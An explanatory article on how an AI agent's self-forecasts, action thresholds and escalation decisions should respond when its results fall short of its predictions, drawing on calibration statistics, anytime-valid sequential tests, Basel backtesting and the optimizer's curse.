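# Should an AI agent become more cautious when its results fall short of its own predictions?

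## What does it mean for an agent to fall short of its own predictions?

An AI agent is a computer system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, sending messages or steering a robot, without a person directing every step. Many current agents run on language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it. Such an agent can estimate its chance of success before it starts a task, such as an 80% chance of fixing a bug. An agent falls short of its own predictions when its results over a run of tasks are worse than it estimated. The agent or the people who run it then have to decide whether it should act more cautiously.

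The problem is older than language models. Since the 1950s, statisticians have studied classifiers that may decline to answer. Hospitals face a similar problem when a risk calculator that worked in one region overestimates risk in another.

### Forecast, act or step back, compare

A householder with a dripping faucet can try to fix it herself or call a plumber. She thinks she has a 90% chance of fixing it, and if she tries, she will know by evening whether it still drips. One failure is very weak evidence against her estimate, since she should expect to fail one time in ten. But if she attempts ten such repairs over a year, gives herself a 90% chance each time, and only six hold, she has some reason to doubt her estimates.

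Software agents go round the same loop. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe an engineer who wants a coding agent to repair an error in a login service. Before any code exists she asks for the chance of success and gets 72%. The agent writes its patch, a reviewing agent puts the chance at 92%, and the patch fails. (In their experiments the agent that estimates and the agent that codes share one underlying model, so the number is close to a prediction about oneself.)

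A self-prediction, or forecast, is the probability of success that an agent assigns to its own attempt before the result is known. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026), the agent states at every step the probability that the whole episode will succeed. The probability that the next action is correct would be a poor substitute, because a long task can be completed in many ways and often has no single right next action.

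After making a forecast, an agent can act, abstain or escalate. It abstains when it declines to act or answer, and it escalates, or defers, when it hands the decision to a person or another system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys systems of both sorts. They usually compare a confidence score with a threshold and return no prediction when the score is too low, after which a human expert may take over.

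In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), a language model receives nine work contracts in sequence, each for a coding task that pays $1 for success and takes away $1 for failure. The model states its chance of success, accepts or declines, and receives the result of each contract it accepts. Earlier contracts remain in its context. A declined contract produces no result, so the model can check its forecasts only on the tasks it took. An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens before a task ends. The robot algorithm in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) measures how surprising the robot's actual state is, given the state it predicted, and uses that measure to choose when to reassess its confidence in finishing the job.

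### Shortfall, calibration and discrimination

The shortfall is the average forecast minus the actual success rate. For the householder it is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3. Medical statisticians call this kind of comparison calibration-in-the-large, and Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, rank it as the least demanding of four levels.

An agent is calibrated in the fuller sense when its forecasts match its success rates at every level, so that tasks forecast at 80% succeed 80% of the time and tasks forecast at 30% succeed 30% of the time. An agent can have almost no shortfall and still be badly calibrated. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) inferred from GPT-5-mini's behavior that the model put its own accuracy at 80% on average, when it was actually 78%. For particular groups of cases, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low (loan applications) to 27 points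 too high (toxic comments), but these errors largely cancelled out in the average. Overconfidence is miscalibration in which forecasts are higher than success rates, and it is the norm among current agents. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found that all fourteen models it tested on long engineering tasks overestimated their scores, by 21 points on average.

Discrimination is a separate skill, the ability to give higher forecasts to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so subtracting 20 points from every forecast leaves it unchanged, as long as none hits zero.

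Van Calster and colleagues describe a case where this had consequences. Two British calculators of heart disease risk, tested on two million patients, discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 and 0.776. The one with the higher AUROC overestimated risk. If doctors treat everyone above a 20% risk, the well-calibrated calculator selects 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selects 206. Anyone who compares a forecast with a fixed threshold needs the level of the forecast to be accurate, and AUROC doesn't measure that.

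### The action threshold

Where the threshold should lie follows from two costs. Suppose that escalating a task costs c_l (l for the labor of the person who takes it over), that a wrong action costs a larger amount c_w, and that a right action costs nothing. An agent that acts with chance of success p pays c_w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. An agent that escalates pays c_l for certain. Acting is worthwhile when

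(1 − p) × c_w ≤ c_l,

and rearranging gives

p ≥ 1 − c_l/c_w.

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the lowest forecast at which the agent acts instead of escalating. It depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs twice as much as escalating, the threshold is 0.5; at ten times it is 0.9, and at fifty times it is 0.98. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only this threshold minimizes the expected cost if the forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Forecasts that run too high have the same effect as a lower threshold.

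Jiang (2026), in *Answer or Abstain*, traces the rule to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Under this rule, an agent choosing between two answers gains nothing by escalating once the penalty for escalating reaches half the penalty for an error, because it always gives at least one answer a probability of 0.5 or more. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the rule to mark language models' exams. The model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, and it gets 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. Measured from full marks, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a mistake loses 4, so the formula above gives 0.75 again.

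In practice, someone has to supply the costs. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) calculates the cost of escalation as reviewers' time multiplied by their hourly rate. Estimates of the cost of an undetected error are usually much less certain.

The simple formula also assumes that whoever receives the task gets it right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, drops that assumption for an agent that hands work to a stronger model, which is correct with probability q. When the agent is about to give its final answer, the threshold becomes q − c_l/c_w, which equals the simple formula when q = 1. If an error (c_w) is four times as bad as handing over (c_l), lowering q from 1 to 0.9 lowers the threshold from 0.75 to 0.65, because the stronger model may also be wrong.

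### Twenty tasks

Consider an agent that loses 1 point when it escalates a task to a reliable person and 4 points when it makes an error. Its threshold for acting is therefore a 0.75 chance of success. It forecasts a 0.80 chance on each of 20 tasks, so it acts on all of them. It succeeds on 12, fewer than the 16 its forecasts implied.

The agent expected 16 successes and 4 errors, for a total cost of 16, or 0.8 per task. It made 8 errors, for a total cost of 32, or 1.6 per task. Its success rate was 0.60 instead of the predicted 0.80, a shortfall of 0.20. Escalating every task would have cost 20, or 1 per task. Each of the agent's 20 decisions was correct given its forecast, but together they cost 12 more than escalating everything. The forecasts also had no discrimination, since all 20 were the same.

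A shortfall does not always cause this kind of harm. An agent with the same costs that forecasts a 0.95 chance of success and succeeds on 16 of 20 tasks has a shortfall of 0.15, but its average cost is only 0.8 per task, and it was right to act. An inflated forecast harms the choice between acting and escalating when the forecast is above the threshold and the true chance of success is below it.

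### What "more conservative" can mean

People who say that the twenty-task agent should now be more conservative may mean different things. One is a higher action threshold, so that the agent needs more confidence before it acts. Another is more escalation, so that a larger share of tasks goes to a person. Either change can happen without the other. The agent's forecast for each task is 0.80, so if its threshold rises from 0.75 to 0.79, it still acts on all 20 tasks. If its forecasts drop to 0.60 and the threshold stays at 0.75, it escalates all 20.

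An agent can also be cautious by continuing to act but taking smaller steps, or steps that someone can undo. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that this matters more for agents than for chatbots because a reader can notice a chatbot's bad answer and discard it, whereas an agent's mistake has already changed something outside the conversation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some change nothing (reading a file), some have an exact inverse (renaming a file), some can only be remedied at a cost (canceling a booking for a fee), and some can't be remedied at all. It recommends rearranging the work so that the irreversible steps come late.

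This kind of caution lowers c_w in the formula. Suppose the twenty-task agent makes its changes in a test copy, which reduces the cost of an error from 4 to 2. The threshold drops to 0.5. The same 8 errors now cost 16 in total, or 0.8 per task, so acting beats escalating even at a success rate of 0.60. An agent that acts more carefully therefore has good reason to accept a lower threshold and escalate less, whereas caution in the other two senses would mean doing the opposite.

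### Missing a forecast and missing a target

The people who run an agent often have a risk target, which is the average loss or failure rate they are willing to accept. They can set it without consulting the agent's forecasts.

Engineers who run large websites have long distinguished between missing a prediction and missing a target. Google Cloud describes a service whose target allows 0.1% errors and whose normal rate is 0.05%. A month at 0.08% would be worse than expected but would still meet the target. Under Google's *Example Error Budget Policy*, a team halts changes and releases, apart from exempted ones, if its service has exceeded its error allowance over four weeks. The halt depends on the target, regardless of what the engineers predicted.

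The twenty-task agent forecast a failure rate of 20% and had one of 40%. If its work consists of rough drafts that an editor will review anyway, its operators might tolerate a failure rate of 50%, and the agent would meet that target despite falling short of its forecasts. If they tolerate only 15% and the agent succeeds on 16 tasks, exactly as forecast, it misses the target without falling short of its forecasts. The operators could have seen this in advance, since a forecast of 0.80 on every task implies a failure rate of 20%.

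If an agent misses a target but its forecasts were accurate, the forecasts don't need correcting. The people in charge need a stricter threshold for acting, a better agent or a looser target. When results fall short of the agent's forecasts, this casts doubt on the forecasts and on every decision to act that relied on them, including those that turned out well.

### Why the results might be worse

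An agent sometimes falls short of its predictions only because of bad luck. An agent whose chance of success really is 0.80 on each task will occasionally succeed on only 12 of 20, and any change it makes in response is a reaction to noise.

The shortfall may instead come from biased forecasts. The agent works as well as before but gives numbers that are too high, as the householder may say "nine in ten" about jobs that succeed six times in ten. The fix can be small. Van Calster and colleagues note that updating a regression-based medical calculator may begin with changing its intercept, the constant that raises or lowers all its estimates together.

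A wrong model is a more serious fault. Hendrickx and colleagues give the example of a classifier that can only draw straight lines but has to separate two groups divided by a curve. More data will not fix this, because no straight line separates the groups correctly. An agent with this problem could lower its forecasts until they were correct on average and still be wrong about which tasks it can do.

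Finally, the environment may have changed, making once-accurate forecasts inaccurate. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of fertility clinics, where transferring fewer embryos and using better freezing methods may make models that predict treatment success less well calibrated. An agent faces a similar problem when it practices on one set of cases and is tested on another. The engineering solutions that Cole and colleagues collected scored 18 points lower on hidden cases than on the cases provided for development, while the agents had expected a drop of 5.5 points.

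An agent that predicted 16 successes in 20 tasks but achieved 12 may have been unlucky, or it may have biased forecasts, a wrong model, or an environment that changed abruptly. If it was unlucky, it should succeed on about 16 of the next 20 tasks; if its forecasts are biased, it should succeed on about 12 again. A wrong model tends to concentrate the failures in particular kinds of task, and an abrupt change in the environment tends to concentrate them after a particular date.

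## How large must a shortfall be before it is more than bad luck?

The twenty-task agent forecast a 0.80 chance of success on every task and succeeded on 12. To judge whether bad luck could explain this, one can ask how often an agent with correct forecasts would do at least as badly. If the tasks are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, the chance of exactly k successes in n tasks is

C(n, k) × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n−k),

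where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick the k tasks that succeed. Adding this up from k = 0 to k = 12 with n = 20 gives 3.2%, or about one chance in 31. The same 60% success rate means much less after fewer tasks:

| Tasks | Successes | Chance of doing this badly if 0.80 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 26% |
| 10 | 6 | 12% |
| 20 | 12 | 3.2% |
| 40 | 24 | 0.3% |

If an agent's true success rate is 0.80, its observed rate will typically differ from that by about 18 percentage points over five tasks (one standard deviation), 9 points over twenty and 6 over forty, through luck alone. A shortfall of 20 points is therefore ordinary after five tasks but very unusual after forty.

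These figures assume the tasks are independent. If one broken tool caused five of the eight failures, those five are closer to a single piece of bad luck, and the 3.2% figure makes the record look worse than it is.

### Checking after every task

By a common convention, a result counts against a hypothesis if it would have less than a 5% chance of occurring if the hypothesis were true. The agent's record meets that standard, but only if someone decided beforehand to check once, after 20 tasks. An operator who watches results come in will want to check after every task, which gives a sound agent, one whose chance of success really is at least 0.80 each time, many chances to fail the test by bad luck. An agent whose chance of success is exactly 0.80 has a 4% chance of failing its first two tasks, which would already be enough to fail the test. If the operator repeats the test after each of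 the 20 tasks, that agent will fail it at least once about 11% of the time.

The risk of a false alarm grows the longer someone keeps checking the results. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, studied companies that compare two versions of a web page and watch the statistics on a dashboard. With 10,000 visitors, constant checking can more than double the rate of false positives. Someone who keeps collecting data until the result is significant at the 5% level is certain to get there eventually, even if the two versions are identical. A statistician later called this "sampling to a foregone conclusion", but Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace objections to it back to the 1940s, when the mathematician William Feller noticed the practice in research on extrasensory perception.

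*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined systems in which one language model grades a product's output and a monitor checks the grader for changes. On streams where nothing had changed, a standard test at the 5% level, rerun at every new observation, raised false alarms on 75% of streams in one dataset and 67% in another. A test designed for constant checking raised them on about 3%.

### A score that anyone can check at any time

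Ramdas and colleagues describe such a test as a bet. A skeptic starts with $1 and bets against the agent at the odds its forecasts imply. Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.80 chance of success on each task, and she believes the true rate is 0.60. After each task, her money is multiplied by the probability she gave the result divided by the probability the agent gave it. A failure multiplies her money by 0.40/0.20 = 2, and a success by 0.60/0.80 = 0.75.

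If the agent's forecasts are right, she can expect to gain nothing, because the average multiplier is

0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.

Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the skeptic's chance of winning a large amount by luck. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that in a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. Likewise, the skeptic's chance of ever turning her $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. To see why, suppose she stops as soon as she has $20. Because every bet is fair, her average outcome is at most $1. She can never go into debt, so if she reached $20 more than 5% of the time, her average would exceed $1.

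The operator can keep a running score that starts at 1, double it after each failure, multiply it by 0.75 after each success, and raise an alarm if it reaches 20. If the agent's chance of success on each task is at least 0.80, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the agent works and however often anyone checks the score. This holds even if the tasks are not independent.

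After 12 successes and 8 failures, the score is 0.75^12 × 2^8, or about 8.1, which is below the alarm threshold of 20. The alarm could still have gone off earlier if the failures were bunched together. For example, if the first five tasks had all failed, the score would have reached 32. After 24 successes in 40 tasks, the score is about 66. If an agent's true success rate is 60%, the logarithm of its score grows by an average of 0.6 × ln 0.75 + 0.4 × ln 2 ≈ 0.105 per task. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the agent should trigger the alarm after roughly 29 tasks.

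The one-time binomial test would have rejected the forecasts at 20 tasks, so constant checking delays the alarm. An operator who can commit to a maximum number of tasks can avoid some of this delay. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that such an operator can use an alarm level below 20 and still stop early, but may lose the 5% guarantee if they keep monitoring past the maximum.

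Real agents give different forecasts for different tasks, and the score can account for this by giving more weight to failures that the agent thought were unlikely. If the skeptic always believes that the chance of success is 20 percentage points lower than the forecast, a failure on a task forecast at 95% multiplies the score by 0.25/0.05 = 5, while a failure on a task forecast at 50% multiplies it by only 0.70/0.50 = 1.4.

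The skeptic's belief affects how fast the test works, but not its false-alarm rate. If the agent's true success rate is 0.70, the score barely grows with the multipliers 2 and 0.75, and the alarm would take about 460 tasks. A skeptic who bet on 0.70 from the start would need about 106. Ramdas and colleagues suggest splitting the initial dollar among several beliefs. With half on 0.60 and half on 0.70, the total reaches $20 by the time either half has grown 40-fold. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, splitting the dollar this way raises the wait from about 29 tasks to at most about 35.

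The score is also how many times more likely the results are if the true success rate is 0.60 than if it is 0.80. Someone who initially considered the two rates equally likely should put the probability that the rate is 0.60 at 8.1/9.1, or 89%, after the first twenty tasks. Someone who initially favored the agent's forecast of 0.80 by nine to one should put it at 47%. The first starting point seems more reasonable for current agents, since they are usually overconfident. An operator could therefore have good reason to act on a score of 8.1 rather than wait for 20.

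### Which changes deserve an alarm

With enough data, a well-designed test will detect even a shortfall too small to act on. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that an alarm should go off only when a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Their procedure uses labeled data from before deployment to calculate an upper bound on the model's original error rate. As new results arrive, it calculates lower bounds on the current error rate that, with high probability, are all valid at once. The alarm goes off when a lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the true increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is below a limit the operators set, even if the data drift slowly.

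In one experiment, researchers trained a network on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, tolerating a drop in accuracy of up to 10 percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others, and shifted the digits in the rest. Only shifting the digits consistently harmed the network's accuracy, though to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. An alarm for any change in the images would also have gone off for the harmless distortions.

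An agent's forecasts could replace the original error rate. With a tolerance of 10 points, the twenty-task agent would trigger an alarm only once its results established a failure rate above 30%. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that results can also be compared with a fixed number, such as 80% accuracy, which would suit an operator with a risk target. Either way, someone has to check the outcomes of at least some tasks, and those outcomes may arrive late.

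The grades may also be wrong. If a language model grades the agent's work and its provider releases a stricter version, the agent's success rate will drop even though its work is as good as before. Li suggests having the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of 200 examples that people have already labeled. The agent's work can't affect those scores, so if they shift, the grader has changed.

Similar tests can work within a single task. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes E-valuator, a method that scores an agent's work after every step and raises an alarm when the sequence of scores is sufficiently more likely in a failed attempt than in a successful one. The operator has to estimate both likelihoods from past runs, which weakens the guarantee, and those runs must resemble the new ones. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a different monitor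 calibrated on one language model raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs. After recalibration on the second model, its AUROC rose from 0.53, close to chance, to 0.89. A test of an agent's stated forecasts avoids this problem, because how often a sound agent should fail can be calculated from the forecasts.

### Correcting too soon and noticing too late

Reacting to every result can make things worse, even when each reaction looks sensible. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who worked on quality control, demonstrated this with a funnel. In the Deming Institute's description, someone drops marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target and tries to get them to stop as close to it as possible. Quality America's *Tampering effects and diagnosis* quotes Deming's four rules for positioning the funnel. The first is to aim it at the target and leave it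 alone. The second is to correct each error by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction.

The second rule doubles the variance, though it sounds better. Suppose a marble lands 3 centimeters to the right by chance. The experimenter moves the funnel 3 centimeters to the left, so the next marble lands 3 centimeters to the left of where it otherwise would have. Each error is now the new noise minus the old noise. The variances of independent quantities add, so the variance doubles and the typical miss grows by 41%. Deming's other two rules are worse. Reshef notes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that under one of them, the experimenter places the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped, and the marbles wander further and further from the target.

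The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* describes a classroom version that uses a catapult. Volunteers who adjusted their aim as they felt necessary produced the most variation. The variation fell substantially when the team instead kept the catapult still and fired it the same way every time.

An agent follows the second funnel rule if, after every 20 tasks, it lowers or raises its forecast by the whole of the last error. If its true success rate is a steady 0.80, the typical gap between its forecast and its results grows from 9 points to 13. It will also succeed on 14 or fewer tasks in about one batch out of five. Its new forecast will then be 0.70 or lower, which is below its action threshold of 0.75, and it will escalate everything at a cost of 1 point per task when acting would have cost 0.8. (Economists have a theory of people who read too much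 into small samples in this way.)

Waiting also loses points if the shortfall is real. If the agent's true success rate is 0.60, it loses an average of 0.6 points, compared with escalating, on each task it takes on before the alarm. With an alarm level of 20, it takes on about 29 tasks first and loses 17 points. Lowering the level to 5 cuts this to about 15 tasks and 9 points, but allows false alarms up to 20% of the time. Raising it to 100 limits false alarms to 1%, but increases the loss to 26 points.

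The best alarm level depends on how long a false alarm lasts, so a restriction that is easy to reverse needs less evidence than a lasting one. Suppose the operator thinks success rates of 0.60 and 0.80 are equally likely. If a person will review the agent after 50 escalated tasks and put it back to work if it is sound, a false alarm loses only 10 points, and an alarm level of 5 is better than 20. If the agent will escalate 1,000 tasks before anyone reviews it, a false alarm loses 200 points, and a level of 20 is better than 5.

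Smaller changes take longer to detect. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives an expected delay that is shorter for larger increases in risk. In one of Li's datasets, the median delay was 120 items when the grader's scores shifted by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 498 items when they shifted by 0.07 or less.

The running score is also slow to detect a decline that follows a long good run. An agent that succeeds on 80 of its first 100 tasks has a score of about 0.0001. If its success rate then drops to 0.60, the score takes about 116 tasks to reach 20. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution: start a new test at every task and raise an alarm when any test does. This weakens the guarantee, because a monitor that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm. With an alarm level of 1,000, a sound agent completes at least 1,000 tasks on average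 before a false alarm, and the monitor detects a drop to 0.60 after roughly 66 tasks, whenever the drop happens.

### The Basel traffic light

Banking regulators have dealt with this problem since the 1990s. Large banks use their own models to forecast how much they might lose on trading, and those forecasts affect how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank whose forecasts are too optimistic would hold too little. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, therefore requires banks to compare their forecasts with their results.

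Under the current version of the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, effective since January 2023, a bank forecasts each day a loss that it should exceed on only 1% of days. This figure is its value-at-risk. A day on which the loss is larger is an exception, and so is a day for which the bank can't produce the numbers. The bank counts exceptions twice, once for its actual losses and once for those it would have had if it had not traded during the day, and the higher count applies. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average in 250 trading days, or about a year. The number of exceptions determines a multiplier in the bank's capital requirement:

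| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Chance that an accurate model has at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 1.50 | 100% |
| Amber | 5 | 1.70 | 10.8% |
| Amber | 6 | 1.76 | 4.1% |
| Amber | 7 | 1.83 | 1.4% |
| Amber | 8 | 1.88 | 0.4% |
| Amber | 9 | 1.92 | 0.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% |

The probabilities come from the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, which also explains why there are three zones. If supervisors rejected every model with five or more exceptions, they would reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of models whose losses exceed the forecast on 3% of days instead of the intended 1%. If they waited for ten exceptions, they would almost never reject an accurate model, but they would accept 77.9% of those inaccurate models. No single cutoff keeps both errors low, so the Committee chose a response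 that gets stricter as exceptions accumulate.

In the green zone, supervisors generally do nothing. In the amber zone, they raise the multiplier, but should first encourage the bank to supply more information about its model. In the red zone, they raise the multiplier automatically or may forbid the bank to use the model. Individual trading desks face a stricter rule. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year must switch to a standard formula set by the regulators. It must also switch if it has more than 30 exceptions to a less extreme forecast, which losses should exceed on 2.5% of days.

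The increases are meant to offset the error in the forecasts. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that losses exceed the forecast on 2% of days instead of 1%. If daily results follow a normal distribution, making the forecast about 13% larger would correct this, and 1.50 × 1.13 is about 1.70. The Committee acknowledges that extreme losses are often more common than a normal distribution implies, which would require a larger correction.

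The zone boundaries have not changed since the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), although the middle zone was then yellow and the basic multiplier was 3. Banks then counted their exceptions every quarter over the previous twelve months, so the false-alarm rate of 10.8% applied to each count, not to a bank's whole history. Even with one independent count per year, a bank with an accurate model would have about a two-in-three chance of entering the middle zone at least once in ten years. This is acceptable under the rule because the first increase in the multiplier is modest. A newer method would limit false alarms over the whole period. *On E-Backtesting* (Oestmann and Dickhaus, 2026) studies a running score for banks' forecasts that works like the skeptic's bets, and calculates how many days of data it needs.

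Critics of the 1996 framework doubted that any model could meaningfully be called "accurate" in markets that keep changing. One contributor to *Panel Discussion* objected that the framework let banks explain exceptions away, and that it accepted "bad luck" as an explanation. Raising a bank's capital requirement when it misses its own forecasts may also tempt the bank to distort those forecasts.

The Committee's guidance explains how to set the zones for other sample sizes. For twenty forecasts of 0.80, the amber zone would begin at seven failures and the red zone at twelve. The agent's eight failures fall in the amber zone, so its operators would ask for an explanation and make it somewhat more cautious, but not yet take it out of service.

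## Should the agent lower its forecasts or raise its threshold?

Suppose the operators have enough results to be sure that the twenty-task agent's forecasts run 0.20 too high. They can lower the forecasts or raise the action threshold by that amount. If the bias is the same on every task, both changes lead to the same decisions.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write a biased forecast as p + μ, where p is the true chance of success and μ is a constant. If τ* is the correct threshold, the agent acts when p + μ ≥ τ*, which is the same as acting when

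p ≥ τ* − μ.

With τ* = 0.75 and μ = 0.20, the agent in effect attempts any task whose true chance of success is at least 0.55. When the chance is exactly 0.55, attempting the task loses 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 points on average, while escalating it loses 1.

Subtracting 0.20 from the forecasts turns 0.80 into 0.60, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so the agent escalates. Adding 0.20 to the threshold leaves the forecast at 0.80 but raises the threshold to 0.95, so the agent also escalates. The two corrections give the same result on every other task, because under both the agent escalates when its original forecast p is below 0.95.

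### Counting the evidence twice

Making both corrections is a mistake. Suppose the agent forecasts a 0.97 chance of success on a task whose true chance is 0.77. If it only lowers its forecast to 0.77, it still clears the original threshold of 0.75 and acts. If it only raises its threshold to 0.95, its original forecast of 0.97 clears that too. If it does both, it compares 0.77 with 0.95 and escalates. Escalating loses only 0.08 points on this task, but the agent would then escalate every task, because acting would require an uncorrected forecast of 1.15 and a forecast cannot exceed 1.

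The agent could easily be corrected twice for the same bad results if different people control its forecasts and its threshold. The developers might recalibrate the forecasts while the operators raise the threshold. The simplest protection is to let the threshold depend only on costs, because a low success rate is no evidence about what an error costs. If the operators learn that an error costs ten times as much as escalating, the threshold should rise to 0.90 even if the forecasts are perfect.

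Corrected forecasts are also easier to reuse. In a test copy, for example, errors do less harm, so the correct threshold drops to 0.50. An operator who had dealt with the bias by raising the threshold to 0.95 would have to remember to lower it to 0.70 rather than 0.50.

Uncertainty about the size of the bias doesn't by itself justify an extra margin. If the agent's true success rate is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.80, acting costs 1.6 or 0.8 points, an average of 1.2, which is what it would cost at a known rate of 0.70. (Operators who could not survive a run of failures have reasons to care about more than the average.)

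### Biases that vary

A bias of exactly 0.20 on every task is impossible if some tasks have a true chance of success above 0.80, because forecasts stop at 1. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version of the equivalence using the calibration curve, which gives the actual success rate at each level of forecast. If the curve never falls as forecasts rise, the operator can find the forecast at which the curve reaches 0.75 and make that the new threshold. The agent then makes the same decisions as it would with fully corrected forecasts. Both methods require someone to estimate the curve.

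If the curve dips, only correcting the forecasts works. For example, an agent might be most certain when it has misunderstood the task, so that tasks it forecasts at 0.95 succeed less often than tasks it forecasts at 0.85. Any threshold low enough to let the agent attempt the 0.85 tasks would also let it attempt the 0.95 tasks, which fail more often.

A forecast does harm only when it falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The twenty-task agent then loses an average of 4 × |actual success rate − 0.75| points per forecast, or 0.6 points when the actual rate is 0.60. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested this formula on hate-speech detection, with six models and fourteen datasets. It accounted for 88% of the variation in how much recalibration improved decisions, while standard measures of calibration error predicted that improvement very poorly. An operator who knows only the size of a shortfall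 therefore can't tell how much correcting it would help.

### When one forecast covers two kinds of task

Now suppose that half the tasks forecast at 0.80 are routine and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half involve unfamiliar code and succeed 30% of the time. The overall success rate is still 60%, so the operators correct every forecast to 0.60. The corrected forecasts are calibrated, but the agent escalates all of these tasks, including the routine ones.

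| Policy | Average cost per task |
|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 1.6 |
| Escalate everything | 1.0 |
| Attempt routine tasks, escalate the rest | 0.7 |

The correction helped, but neither a further correction nor any threshold can reach 0.7, because both treat tasks with the same forecast alike. The agent needs information that distinguishes the two kinds of task. A check that distinguished them perfectly would be worth using if it took away less than 0.3 points per task.

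Perez-Lebel and colleagues call this hidden variation the grouping loss and measure it by the variance of the true chances among tasks with the same forecast. Here the variance is 0.09 and the average is 0.60, so their formulas give a benefit of between 0 and 0.37 points from separating the tasks. The benefit could be zero because other mixtures of tasks have the same average and variance. For example, if four fifths of the tasks had a true chance of 0.75 and the rest had no chance, the agent would lose nothing by escalating them all.

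Hidden variation matters most when the corrected forecast is near the threshold. If half the tasks have a success rate of 0.85 and half have 0.65, the average is 0.75, and the agent loses an average of 1 point per task whether it attempts them all or escalates them all. If it could tell the halves apart, it would attempt the first and escalate the second, losing an average of 0.8. If the rates were 0.99 and 0.91, averaging 0.95, telling the halves apart would gain nothing, because the agent should attempt both.

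GPT-5-mini is a real example, because its errors on loans and toxic comments nearly cancelled out. A uniform correction would lower its forecasts by about 2 points and leave both errors almost unchanged. Since the operators know which tasks are loans, they can correct each kind of task separately. Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested a method that does this automatically by dividing the cases into regions and using the success rate for each combination of region and forecast. Dividing too finely leaves too few cases in each region.

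In their experiments, more sophisticated ways of recalibrating did no better than a simple one. Training the model further, or training a second model on top of it, improved decisions more, although one version of the second-model approach took about ten million times as much computing time as simple recalibration. Dividing into regions improved decisions less than this extra training did, but took less computing time.

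### The optimizer's curse

An agent's results can also fall short of its predictions when its estimates are unbiased. Suppose it has ten ways to fix a bug, each with a true 0.60 chance of working. It estimates each chance separately, with errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.10, and picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 0.75, so the agent reaches its threshold about half the time. Whenever it acts, its chance of success is still 0.60.

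Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When the options are equally good and the errors independent, the winning estimate is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that when an agent chooses the option with the highest of several unbiased estimates, that option's true value is on average no higher than its estimate. The proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option. That difference averages zero for the best option, because its estimate is unbiased, so it averages zero or more for the chosen one.

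The curse weakens as the options' true values differ more, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally put the average disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations. Their correction (2007) raises this to 0.54, even though the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time.

A threshold has a similar effect when there is only one option. Suppose every task has a true chance of 0.65 and the agent's estimates again have a standard deviation of 0.10. If the agent acts only when its estimate is at least 0.75, it acts on about 16% of tasks, all of which it has overestimated. Its forecasts for those tasks average 0.80, giving a shortfall of 0.15. Its forecasts are still unbiased, since they average 0.65 over all tasks, including the ones it escalated. But they aren't calibrated, because tasks forecast at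 0.80 succeed 65% of the time.

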